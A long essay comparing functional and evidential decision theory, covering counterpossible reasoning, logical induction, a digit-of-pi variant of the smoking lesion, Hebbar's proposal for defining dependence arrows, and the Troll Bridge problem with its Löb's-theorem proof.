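Suppose a robot runs program A, which returns X, and we ask what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. One answer is that A would still have returned X, so the robot must have been running some other code. This makes the robot's source code depend on its policy, and it resembles EDT, since in both cases the agent treats the sort of agent it is as depending on its choice. It is also close to Schwarz's suggestion of supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses Y", which again allows a lesion to be a possible cause of being that kind of agent. FDT needs the other answer, that A itself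 would have returned Y.

Bensinger notes in a comment on riceissa's comparison of decision theories that every deterministic agent has to consider how good each option would be, including the options its code rules out.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives several reasons to doubt such suppositions, starting with how mathematicians use them. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent did the same, supposing that her algorithm two-boxes would let her conclude that box B is empty, but also that it contains $1,000,000 and a round square. The agent who proved P had the same problem, since nearly anything follows from a false statement about what she does.

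Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would still be probabilities. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, or she might wonder whether 0 = 1. But elementary arithmetic implies that her algorithm doesn't return the output she is supposing, so she would be certain both of some axioms and that one of their consequences is false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic principles, applies to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

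His last worry is about how much the supposition covers. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event at a particular time had gone differently, but "FDT returns A in this problem" isn't tied to a time or place. In one of his examples, a woman who knows that having children would make her miserable is deciding whether to have them. She has reason to believe her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have existed, so under FDT she should have them and be miserable. This example counts equally against evidential FDT, because an agent who conditions on F and ignores that she exists reasons in the same way.

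Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They say that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her algorithm returned something else, and doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions. They add that people do this reasonably well when they notice that someone is predicting them. They compare this reasoning to expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false.

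In the 1980s, mathematicians showed that a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would give rise to a very strange elliptic curve. They learned something from this because nobody yet knew whether a counterexample existed. The twin prime example depends on uncertainty in the same way.

### Probabilities for mathematics

Computer scientists rely on this kind of uncertainty when they test whether a large number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test does a short calculation with a randomly chosen smaller number. A prime always passes, while an odd composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. Suppose someone gives a particular odd number a 1% chance of being prime, and it passes ten tests. A composite number would do this less than once in a million tries, so the chance that this one is composite falls below 0.01%. This calculation uses the probability that the number would pass *if it were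 composite*. If the number is in fact prime, that supposition is a counterpossible, but they can still reason from it without difficulty.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed in 2016, is the most fully worked-out method for assigning such probabilities. It works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if someone proves it, and its price, between $0 and $1, serves as its probability. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of each possible value of such a digit will tend towards 10 cents. Once someone proves the digit's value, the price of that value goes to $1 and the others go to zero.

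Conditional probabilities then work in the usual way. Suppose that while the agent is deliberating, "F is '$10'" trades at $0.02, and "F is '$10' and she gets $10" trades at $0.0199. Given that her algorithm returns "$10", the chance that she gets $10 is 0.0199 / 0.02 = 99.5%, so returning "$10" is worth $9.95 in expectation, even if her algorithm would otherwise have returned "$5". The same calculation values the $5 bill at $5 at most, so she takes the $10.

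This works because her choice depends on the prices at the moment she makes it, so in general she can't prove beforehand what she will do. Afterwards she can, and the prices of the options she rejected fall to zero, but she no longer needs them. Sensible prices also require evidence from past cases in which similar agents took $10 bills, so designers usually have the agent try each option a small fraction of the time. Without those trials, a price of 99.5% could just as easily be 2%.

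*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* is about modifying EDT to handle options with probability zero. One general approach is to give the rejected option a tiny probability, calculate its conditional value, and take the limit as the probability goes to zero. But the result may depend on where the tiny probability comes from. If her algorithm has a small chance of returning "$10", the value is $10 however small that chance is. If she takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray strikes, and then has to pay for a $1,000 check-up, the value is always −$990. So the method needs the uncertainty to be about F and not about what happens to her body afterwards.

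Dai's argument that conditioning is enough relies on this kind of logical uncertainty. Christiano, after defending EDT, acknowledged that he had left out an important argument for CDT, the problem of conditioning on the impossible. But that argument is much weaker in the five-and-ten problem if logical uncertainty gives every option a positive probability when the agent chooses. The FDT agent is no better off, since it is hard to see how she could fill in her table for impossible outputs except by asking what she would infer from them.

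Demski, also commenting on riceissa's post, says that "evidential" means basically one thing, and that people can combine evidential reasoning with different theories of uncertainty, including logical induction. On that view, an agent who conditions on "F is '$10'" is still reasoning evidentially. She does exactly what an EDT agent does with ordinary facts, except that she is uncertain about a different kind of fact.

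### A digit of pi

The best argument against stopping there is that dependence, unlike correlation, has a direction. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, because we know that somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was ready. Conditioning gives conditionals of the first kind. Logical uncertainty lets an agent use them in mathematics too, but it doesn't follow that the agent should base its choices on them.

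Here is a case where the choice between them matters. An agent's program uses two distant digits of pi, D and E, which she hasn't worked out. A sealed envelope, which is hers whatever she does, contains $1,000,000 if D is even and nothing if D is odd. She must also decide whether to take or leave a separate $1,000. Her program works as follows:

- If E is between 0 and 7, it returns "leave" when D is even and "take" when D is odd.
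- If E is 8 or 9, it returns whatever her deliberation recommends.

Suppose she initially thinks her deliberation is equally likely to recommend either option. Then F is "leave" with a 90% chance if D is even and a 10% chance if D is odd. These are the smoking rates from the lesion problem, with a digit of pi in place of the lesion. If she conditions on F, "leave" is evidence that D is even. Leaving is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. If she intervenes on F, the chance that D is even stays at 50%.

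| What she supposes | Leave | Take | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on F | $900,000 | $101,000 | leaves the $1,000 |
| Intervenes on F | $500,000 | $501,000 | takes it |
| Conditions or intervenes on her deliberation | $500,400 | $500,600 | takes it |

So FDT and evidential FDT agents disagree. In the smoking lesion, a defender of the collapse claim could reply that a lesion doesn't change what a known function returns. That reply isn't available here, because the agent knows exactly which program she is running and the common cause is a mathematical fact. Kollin's near copies had a similar structure, but most people want those agents to cooperate, while giving up $1,000 to get good news about pi seems much less sensible.

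An evidentialist can answer that the agent is conditioning on the wrong thing. If she conditions instead on her deliberation's recommendation, she learns nothing about D and takes the money, as the bottom row of the table shows. On this view, she controls her deliberation, and the rule about E is only a reflex written into her program. Ahmed gave the same answer when he said that an agent with van Fraassen's smoking gene should consider *trying* to smoke.

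The example avoids this reply only if the digit influences the deliberation itself. Suppose her program uses D to settle how much weight she gives to various arguments. If she can observe this, she learns D's parity before she chooses. Leaving the $1,000 would then give her no further evidence about D, so she takes it. This is the tickle defence applied to arithmetic. Only an agent who can't see some of the inputs to her own reasoning will still leave the money, and she is in much the same position as Demski's robots. The example is therefore less damaging to evidential FDT than the table suggests, but it is still relevant because no real agent can see every step of her own reasoning.

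There is also an argument that conditioning gives the right answer. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes that an agent should evaluate an option by considering possible worlds where she takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. She should also assume that the option is compatible with those unaffected facts. So if she assumes that the unaffected facts determine what she does, she should use EDT. Kment's subject is physical determinism, but her decision doesn't affect the facts about pi either, and together with her program they determine what she does. The rule therefore seems to favour leaving the $1,000. It would also solve the problem for the agent who worries about the demon, since she would never have to imagine a violation of physical law.

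### Defining the arrows

The FDT agent takes the $1,000 because her graph has an arrow from D to F and none from F to D. Without the right arrows, she couldn't distinguish the digit from a predictor that fills the envelope by forecasting F with 90% accuracy. Conditioning on F gives the same figures in both cases, but with the predictor she should leave the $1,000. This leaves the question of where the arrows come from.

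Logical implication often runs both ways. Given that E is 3, for example, "F is 'leave'" and "D is even" each imply the other, even though it is natural to say that her program calculates F from D and that nobody does the reverse. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar suggests defining the direction of dependence through **conditional independence**, that is, by which facts stop or start being evidence about each other once the agent learns a third.

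The pi example shows how this could work. Before the agent knows F, the digits D and E tell her nothing about each other. If she learns that F is "leave", then D must be even if E is between 0 and 7, but still has a 50% chance of being even if E is 8 or 9. So once she knows F, E is evidence about D. Two independent facts that become correlated when one learns a third are typically causes of the third, like the two switches that control a staircase light. If F were the common cause of D and E, they would be correlated at first and independent once she knew F. The arrows therefore run from the digits to F. By the same test, the arrow between F and a prediction of F runs from F to the prediction, because the predictor's occasional errors are independent of F until one learns the prediction.

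Such patterns don't always determine an arrow's direction. With only D and F in the model, an arrow in either direction fits the probabilities equally well. Hebbar grants this but thinks real graphs contain so many variables that some pattern will usually determine it.

A worse difficulty is that the test requires ignorance. An agent who has worked out D, E and F gives each of them a probability of zero or one, and nothing is correlated with anything. Hebbar considers three ways around this:

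- **Rewinding the agent's beliefs** to a time before she knew the facts, or erasing the arguments that established them.
- **Using a logical inductor** and consulting its prices at an earlier step.
- **Comparing the arguments themselves**, so that two facts count as related if an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other. This might work even when the agent already knows both facts.

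None of these is a finished definition. Making an agent forget mathematics is harder than making her forget an observation. One can find out how a program would respond to a different coin toss by changing its input. But a program told that an odd digit is even may calculate the digit and detect the falsehood, and nobody has a principled way to choose which parts of its reasoning to alter. With a logical inductor, the result may also depend on how far one rewinds, because the market's early prices may not yet reflect the connection between F and the prediction, while its later prices already reflect the answer. Hebbar's own formulation of FDT still relies on intuition to draw the graph.

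If one of these definitions succeeded, intervening would still differ from conditioning, even though the graph would consist entirely of facts that an evidentialist accepts about how the agent's beliefs relate to one another. She could even calculate the value of intervening from ordinary conditional probabilities, by working out what "leave" is worth if D is even and if D is odd, and then giving each case its original 50% weight. Conditioning would use weights of 90% and 10% instead. Intervening gives $500,000 and conditioning gives $900,000, so the definition would count against the view that intervening on a mathematical fact is merely conditioning described differently.

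The definition wouldn't explain why the agent should use the 50%. Hebbar personally cares about no content of causality except conditional independence, and reports that Christiano has expressed a similar view. A traditional causalist thinks the arrows mean something more, and would say the agent should hold D fixed because reasoning differently would not have changed the digit. Someone who thinks the arrows only summarise correlations can't easily say that, and needs another reason for ignoring the correlation between D and F. Hebbar is very unsure whether intuition favours the evidential answer or the causal one.

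### Empty or evidential?

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) uses these difficulties to argue against FDT. It claims that nothing could explain how changing one function's output would change the output of another, slightly different function, when both outputs are mathematically necessary. Since most predictors don't run an exact copy of the agent, it concludes that FDT doesn't give a verdict even in Newcomb's problem.

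He then considers the obvious repair of asking how much money the agent would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. That question has an answer, but he says asking it turns FDT into updateless EDT, which tells agents to one-box when the predictor bases its prediction on a gene and to refrain from smoking in the lesion problem. He doesn't think counting only the effects on other algorithms would help, because someone could add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and damages the smoker's health, and the agent would refrain again.

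The essay argues that FDT either has no content or is a kind of EDT, and the second option is a version of the collapse claim. That option is less bad than the essayist suggests, because an evidential FDT agent who can refer to the particular function she runs still smokes, even with the added algorithm. The first option assumes that nobody can find a source for the arrows other than correlation between outputs. Hebbar's proposal is one attempt to find one, though the essayist could fairly reply that it is unfinished.

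One commenter answered the essay with an example that doesn't rely on correlation. An agent in a red room plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. The twin's program is the same as hers, but written in a programming language that swaps capital and small letters. She supposes that her program cooperates and considers the record of its calculation. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, she still has a valid record, so the program also cooperates in the blue room. She can prove that translating the program between the two languages never changes what it does. So her twin cooperates if she does, and by the same reasoning defects if she defects.

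This argument avoids the five-and-ten problem because the agent proves that the two outputs match without first proving what either of them is, so neither conclusion is vacuous. But it supports the evidentialist just as much, because the commenter's method is to assume an output and see what else one can infer, which is what an evidential FDT agent does. The proof also needs an exact translation, so it doesn't work for agents who are only near copies.

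Another defender said that causal graphs have a similar problem, because Pearl's account of what an intervention is looks somewhat circular. A critic answered that other causal theories, such as David Lewis's, never require an agent to suppose anything impossible. In Lewis's theory, the agent considers the closest possible world in which she acts differently. The defender asked whether there is any fact about which world is closest. If there isn't, causalists have also been relying on judgement to choose their counterfactuals, although the worlds they choose among are at least possible.

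### Does FDT need a metaphysics?

A LessWrong post about these debates, also from 2026, argues that people on both sides keep missing what they disagree about. It describes an AI that faces a blackmailer the moment it is created. Like Schwarz's blackmailer, this one spares those he expects to refuse. The AI has had no chance to commit to anything, and paying would now leave it better off, but under FDT it should refuse.

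The post's author thinks that refusing makes sense only if the AI has some unusual beliefs about reality. For instance, it might think that it could be part of the abstract calculation the blackmailer is considering, or that the branches in which nobody blackmails it are also real. He finds such beliefs plausible, and asks FDT's proponents to state them openly instead of arguing about what "rational" means or which agents end up richer.

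Several commenters denied that FDT needs this. They argued that people use probabilities without believing that every possible outcome happens somewhere, and that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also evaluates acts she will never perform. The author answered that a CDT agent could make the act she imagines real by choosing it, whereas an FDT agent who has already received the threat imagines that her refusal would make her own situation impossible.

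That difference is real, but it is the same whether the agent conditions or intervenes. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent who supposes that her algorithm returns "$10" supposes something that would be true if she chose the $10. The blackmailed AI has to set aside what it has observed, whether it then conditions or intervenes on F. So if updateless choice needs a special metaphysics, evidential FDT needs it as much as the published theory does, and ordinary EDT doesn't need it.

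Using the do-operator may require a separate commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and logical objects, and that they speak of agents depending on a function only to simplify the exposition. An agent who conditions can share this agnosticism, since her probabilities describe only what she would infer. An agent who takes the $1,000 because her reasoning doesn't affect pi relies on a fact about which of two mathematical truths depends on the other. She must either explain what makes one depend on the other or define dependence, as Hebbar does, in terms of patterns in her own beliefs.

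## Troll Bridge: a case where conditioning is said to fail

The digit of pi caused trouble only for an agent who couldn't see it affecting her reasoning. In Troll Bridge, the hidden common cause is a flaw in the agent's logic, which she can't rule out however closely she inspects herself. Demski cited this problem when Carlsmith asked for a case where FDT and updateless EDT disagree. He had described it in *Troll Bridge* (2019), where he credits the results to his colleague Sam Eisenstat.

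An agent can cross a river by wading, which is worth 0 to her, or by bridge, which is worth 10 if she crosses safely. A troll will blow up the bridge with her on it, which is worth −10, if and only if she crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, she reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and her reason counts as bad exactly when PA is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction.

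| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Stays off it | 0 | 0 |

Very few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The agent tries to prove what each option would get her and takes the option with the highest value she can prove. If there is a tie, she stays. She can easily prove that staying gets her 0, so she crosses only if she proves that crossing gets her 10. This design handles the five-and-ten problem, because she can prove that taking the $10 bill gets her $10, and that proof is enough for her to take it.

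### The proof

Let L be the statement "if she crosses, she gets −10". The agent can carry out all of the following reasoning in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that she crosses.
3. She crosses only if she has proved that crossing gets her 10. So PA also proves "if she crosses, she gets 10".
4. She can't get both −10 and 10, so PA proves that she doesn't cross.
5. PA can also verify that her search finds the proof in step 3, and that her program crosses when it does. So PA proves that she crosses.
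6. PA has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and she gets −10.
7. So if PA proves L, then L is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

The agent finds this proof. If PA is consistent, she finds no proof that crossing gets her 10, so she does not cross.

Commenters on *Troll Bridge* worked out steps 4 and 5, which the post skips. One also noticed that Demski's first proof applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The proof above avoids this problem by first supposing that PA proves L.

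Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if she crossed. He thinks she should be unsure what would happen. She also reasons as if she could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't blame her for staying, because she acts only on proof and can't prove that the bridge is safe.

### Where an agent who intervenes would stop

The agent treats her act as evidence in step 3. She supposes that she crosses, then infers what must have made her do it. Demski says that proof-based agents treat their acts as if they were observations, adding "I cross" to what they know and seeing what follows. He considers this the basic idea of EDT.

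Eisenstat had described the same structure without a troll in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He calls the inference from the act to the proof search "causally backwards". An agent who intervened on her act in an ordinary causal graph would not make this inference, but Eisenstat says his example shows that we lack a good equivalent for logic.

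If such an equivalent existed, the graph for Troll Bridge might look like this:

F ← consistency of PA → explosion

The explosion also depends on F, since nothing happens if she stays. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent. If she intervenes on F, that chance stays at 1%, so crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. If she conditions on F after proving L, crossing is worth −10.

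Replacing F with the physical act makes no difference, because the agent always does what her program returns. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because she hasn't observed anything. An evidential FDT agent therefore stays off the bridge for the same reason as an EDT agent. If FDT gives a different answer, it is because FDT intervenes on F instead of conditioning on it.

Step 3 is a valid inference about the proof-based agent's program, so an FDT agent can't simply reject it as bad logic. One commenter thought it was the right inference for somebody watching the proof-based agent from outside. But an FDT agent has a different program. She crosses if crossing has the higher value when she intervenes, whether or not PA proves that crossing gets her 10. We therefore can't infer from her crossing that PA proved this, and the argument for L fails. Demski makes this point in *My Current Take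 on Counterfactuals* by saying that a proof that crossing is bad no longer implies that she doesn't cross.

### An agent who could take the risk

In the second version of the problem, the agent can weigh risks, so the result is harder to excuse. She assigns probabilities, giving zero to anything her logic refutes. Under the chicken rule, she takes any option to which she gives probability zero. Otherwise she takes the option with the higher expected value, and stays if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is her reason for crossing.

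Suppose she can prove that crossing gets her −10, and suppose she crosses. She is certain of whatever she can prove, so she must have expected less from crossing than from staying. Only the chicken rule could have made her cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. As before, she can then use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing gets her −10, so she stays.

She leaves her doubts about her own logic out of the calculation. With these payoffs, crossing would be better if she gave the explosion less than a 50% chance. If the explosion's payoff were only -0.000001, crossing would be better unless she were more than 99.99999% sure the bridge would explode. She stays in both cases because she has proved that the bridge would explode if she crossed.

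Demski considers whether this depends on small details of the agent's program. If the agent crossed when the options tied, the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever there was a tie, and the proof would still work. The chicken rule is harder to remove, because it protects the agent from the bad proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Demski calls this a catch-22, since an agent that keeps the rule may never cross the bridge.

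Making her cross at random now and then doesn't solve the problem, since the troll can count that as a bad reason too.

Demski says the argument extends to agents who use logical induction and learn mathematical facts gradually. Such an agent might cross the bridge safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until she finds the proof and stops crossing. He leaves out the derivation, and one commenter questioned him about it. If "provable" means provable in PA, an agent with limited time may cross because she hasn't found the proof. If it means provable by *her*, the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because she can prove only finitely many things. Demski replied that Critch's version of the theorem for bounded searches can be used instead, but that it needs extra assumptions because a limited search may miss the right proof. His claim about gradual learners is therefore less well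 supported than the other two versions.

Agents who don't reason about proofs can cross. An agent who learns only from rewards will keep crossing if she starts out optimistic enough, even if the troll punishes random crossings. Demski therefore requires that a true Troll Bridge stop the agent whatever her starting beliefs, and that she seem to have a way to avoid being stopped. A troll who blows up every unfamiliar traveller would meet the first requirement but not the second, and nobody would call it irrational to avoid him.

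### Is staying a mistake?

Some readers think the agent is right not to cross. According to one commenter, the agent reasons that she would cross only if she had proved that it was safe, which would mean proving her own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can do that, so if she crosses, the bridge explodes.

Demski agrees that this isn't obviously crazy, but he suspects it is circular. He compares the agent to a chess player who could put her queen in danger to force checkmate in four moves. She thinks only poor players endanger their queens, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. After an exchange with the commenter, Demski concedes that it can be reasonable to expect more bad moves after a bad one. He still rejects calling a move bad *only* because of the blunders that would follow, while expecting those blunders only because the move is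 bad.

By that standard, he thought the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly, since she never takes risks and can't prove that the bridge is safe. But an agent who uses probabilities could cross as a calculated risk. This second agent has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish, so her argument seemed circular to him.

Other defenders accept that the agent has some control over whether arithmetic is consistent. If PA proved that she wouldn't cross and she then crossed, PA would be inconsistent. Demski finds this view less absurd than it sounds, and says his verdict on proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is reasonable. He objects that she expects the explosion partly because she expects it, and that she gets 0 when she could have had 10.

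Another commenter suggested that an evidentialist could cross by noting that she is generally reasonable, concluding that the bridge is probably safe, and thinking no further. Demski replied that EDT has no rule for when to stop thinking. The proof is short, so she would have to stop before she had thought enough to form reliable beliefs about anything else. She would need a way to ignore mathematics exactly when ignoring it helps. Hebbar's agent needs the same thing to keep her $10 after proving that burning it is associated with survival.

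One could also complain that the troll is unfair. A commenter pointed out that if crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad counts as a bad reason, the same argument seems to apply to an agent who uses counterfactuals. Demski answered that such a troll would punish everyone who departs from EDT, and then nobody should cross. He thinks the troll should define a bad reason in a way that supporters of the theory under test would accept.

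So agents with different theories may face different trolls, and their winnings aren't always comparable. A troll who punishes only the chicken rule won't punish an FDT agent who doesn't use it. The original troll allows a fairer comparison, because he checks only whether PA is consistent. The agent who uses probabilities stays off his bridge too, provided she gives probability zero only to what she can disprove. The chicken rule could then make her cross only if PA had proved that she wouldn't. PA could also prove that the rule would make her cross, so PA would be inconsistent. An FDT agent who crosses the same bridge gets 10, assuming PA is consistent.

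### A lesion the agent can't check for

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both her crossing and the explosion of the bridge. Staying off the bridge doesn't make her logic consistent, just as refusing a cigarette doesn't remove a lesion.

The tickle defence helps much less here. It protects a smoker because she can notice her urge, but the agent at the bridge would need to know whether her logic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem she can't prove within that logic that it is. Demski has often defended EDT against cases like the smoking lesion, but he says those defences don't work here.

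In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin also describes Troll Bridge as a logical version of the smoking lesion. Kollin reports that people think the counterfactual version of updateless decision theory gives the right answer, but finds it unclear what we should learn from the case. Kollin's case of near copies has a similar graph, but in it the evidential agent gets the more attractive result.

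The two correlations have different sources, though. The near copies would tend to choose alike whatever either of them believed about the correlation. At the bridge, crossing is a sign of faulty logic only because the agent refuses to cross while her logic is sound. If she were willing to take the risk, her crossing would not be evidence of a fault. An evidentialist might try to use the correlation between near copies and ignore the one at the bridge, but she would need a rule for telling them apart before she has finished deciding.

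### Ideal reasoners and real ones

Garrabrant defends EDT differently, while admitting that it can fail. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he says that EDT is obviously correct as philosophy, in the way that Bayesian probability is. He considers CDT uglier but says it gives the same answers in ideal conditions. Real agents are never in ideal conditions, because they are part of the world they reason about, and he thinks CDT's structure is better suited to getting the right answer from strange beliefs. He warns that an agent who naively pretends to be an ideal reasoner can cause a catastrophe. He sees the tools for avoiding this as more than hacks, since any agent inside the world has to cope with not being ideal.

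Troll Bridge partly fits this picture. A perfect Bayesian looking at the world from outside would not need to reason about whether her own logic was sound, whereas the agent at the bridge must. But the agent in the probabilistic version has enough time and computing power. She stays off the bridge because she is certain of everything her logic proves. An agent who didn't always believe what she had proved might cross.

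Demski considers letting agents be sloppy in this way but finds it unprincipled. Believing what one has proved normally improves one's beliefs with no downside, and good reasoning gives the agent no reason to make an exception at this bridge. He thinks Garrabrant's contrast, which he calls "Scott's Paradox", should disappear once there are better concepts of rationality. In his view, an ideal of rationality should give sound advice to agents who are part of the world. He offers logical inductors as a start, because they have guarantees about how well they reason and could run on a large but finite computer.

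### Counterfactuals that would get her across

In the exchange, Demski claims that EDT fails Troll Bridge and that variants of FDT "will often succeed". To check this, we would need a variant with fully defined counterfactuals, but the most precise definitions also have trouble with Troll Bridge.

Proof search was originally one way of making sense of counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to build a decision theory on counterpossibles, one using proof search and the other using graphs. If Demski is right that proof-based agents are essentially evidential, the proof-search attempt to formalise FDT's kind of reasoning produced a kind of EDT.

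A more refined idea counts one statement as a counterfactual consequence of another if the first has a short proof from the second. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture along these lines, and Eisenstat's example was a counterexample to it. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered a revised version, but according to a note at the top, Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction* uses proof length to build a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible worlds. Demski says that Troll Bridge was invented as a challenge to counterfactuals of this type.

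At the other extreme, the theory can leave the agent nearly free to choose her counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes "Permissive CDT", whose main rule is that if she takes an option, what she expected from taking it has to match what happens. She can keep expecting 10 from crossing, no matter what she proves, so she crosses.

The same freedom hurts her in Newcomb's problem. Demski's example has $1 in the small box and a perfect predictor who puts $10 in the large one if she expects one-boxing. Suppose the agent starts out believing that her choice can't affect the contents. If she takes one box and finds $10, she concludes that she would have had $11 from taking both. She never sees the result of the option she rejected, so she can go on believing this forever. The counterfactuals that let her cross the bridge may therefore also lead her to two-box, which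 an FDT agent shouldn't do.

Demski has another objection to Permissive CDT. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones, someone can offer her a Dutch book, a set of bets that she will accept but that is sure to lose her money overall. Eisenstat favoured the permissive approach for some time but came to accept this argument.

Demski proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation the agent actually faces, but that she shouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose that by either method she expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Now suppose, as in step 1, that she proves that crossing gets her −10. Within that supposition, her conditional expectation drops to −10, but her counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so she still crosses and the bridge holds. The proof therefore fails, so outside the supposition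 both expectations remain at 10 and she crosses.

This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute about collapse. The agent chooses the action with the highest conditional expected utility, so an evidentialist could say she follows EDT. Demski concludes from the Dutch book argument that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals. But an agent who *calculates* by conditioning does not cross the bridge, and the two agents differ only in what they would do with a proof that the first agent will never find.

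Conditioning itself might also be repairable. The usual ratio formula for conditional probability forces the agent to expect −10 from crossing once she has proved L. Demski considers replacing the ratio with a basic kind of bet. A bet on getting 10 if she crosses would pay out if she crosses and gets 10, and the bookmaker would refund it if she stays. Its price would depend on how such bets had turned out, and a proof wouldn't have to lower it. An agent using these prices could cross while remaining an evidentialist in spirit, though Demski calls this a radical departure from the ratio formula.

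When he described these ideas in 2021, Demski had not worked out a concrete version of any of them. The published FDT formula doesn't supply one, since it takes the dependency graph as given. If someone gives an FDT agent a graph with an arrow from the consistency of PA to F, she crosses. An evidential FDT agent with the same probabilities doesn't cross, provided she uses the ratio formula and believes whatever she can prove. So replacing the do-operator with ordinary conditioning changes the decision here, even though neither agent has observed anything. Whether every form of conditioning would change it depends on whether Demski's refundable bets can be made to work.
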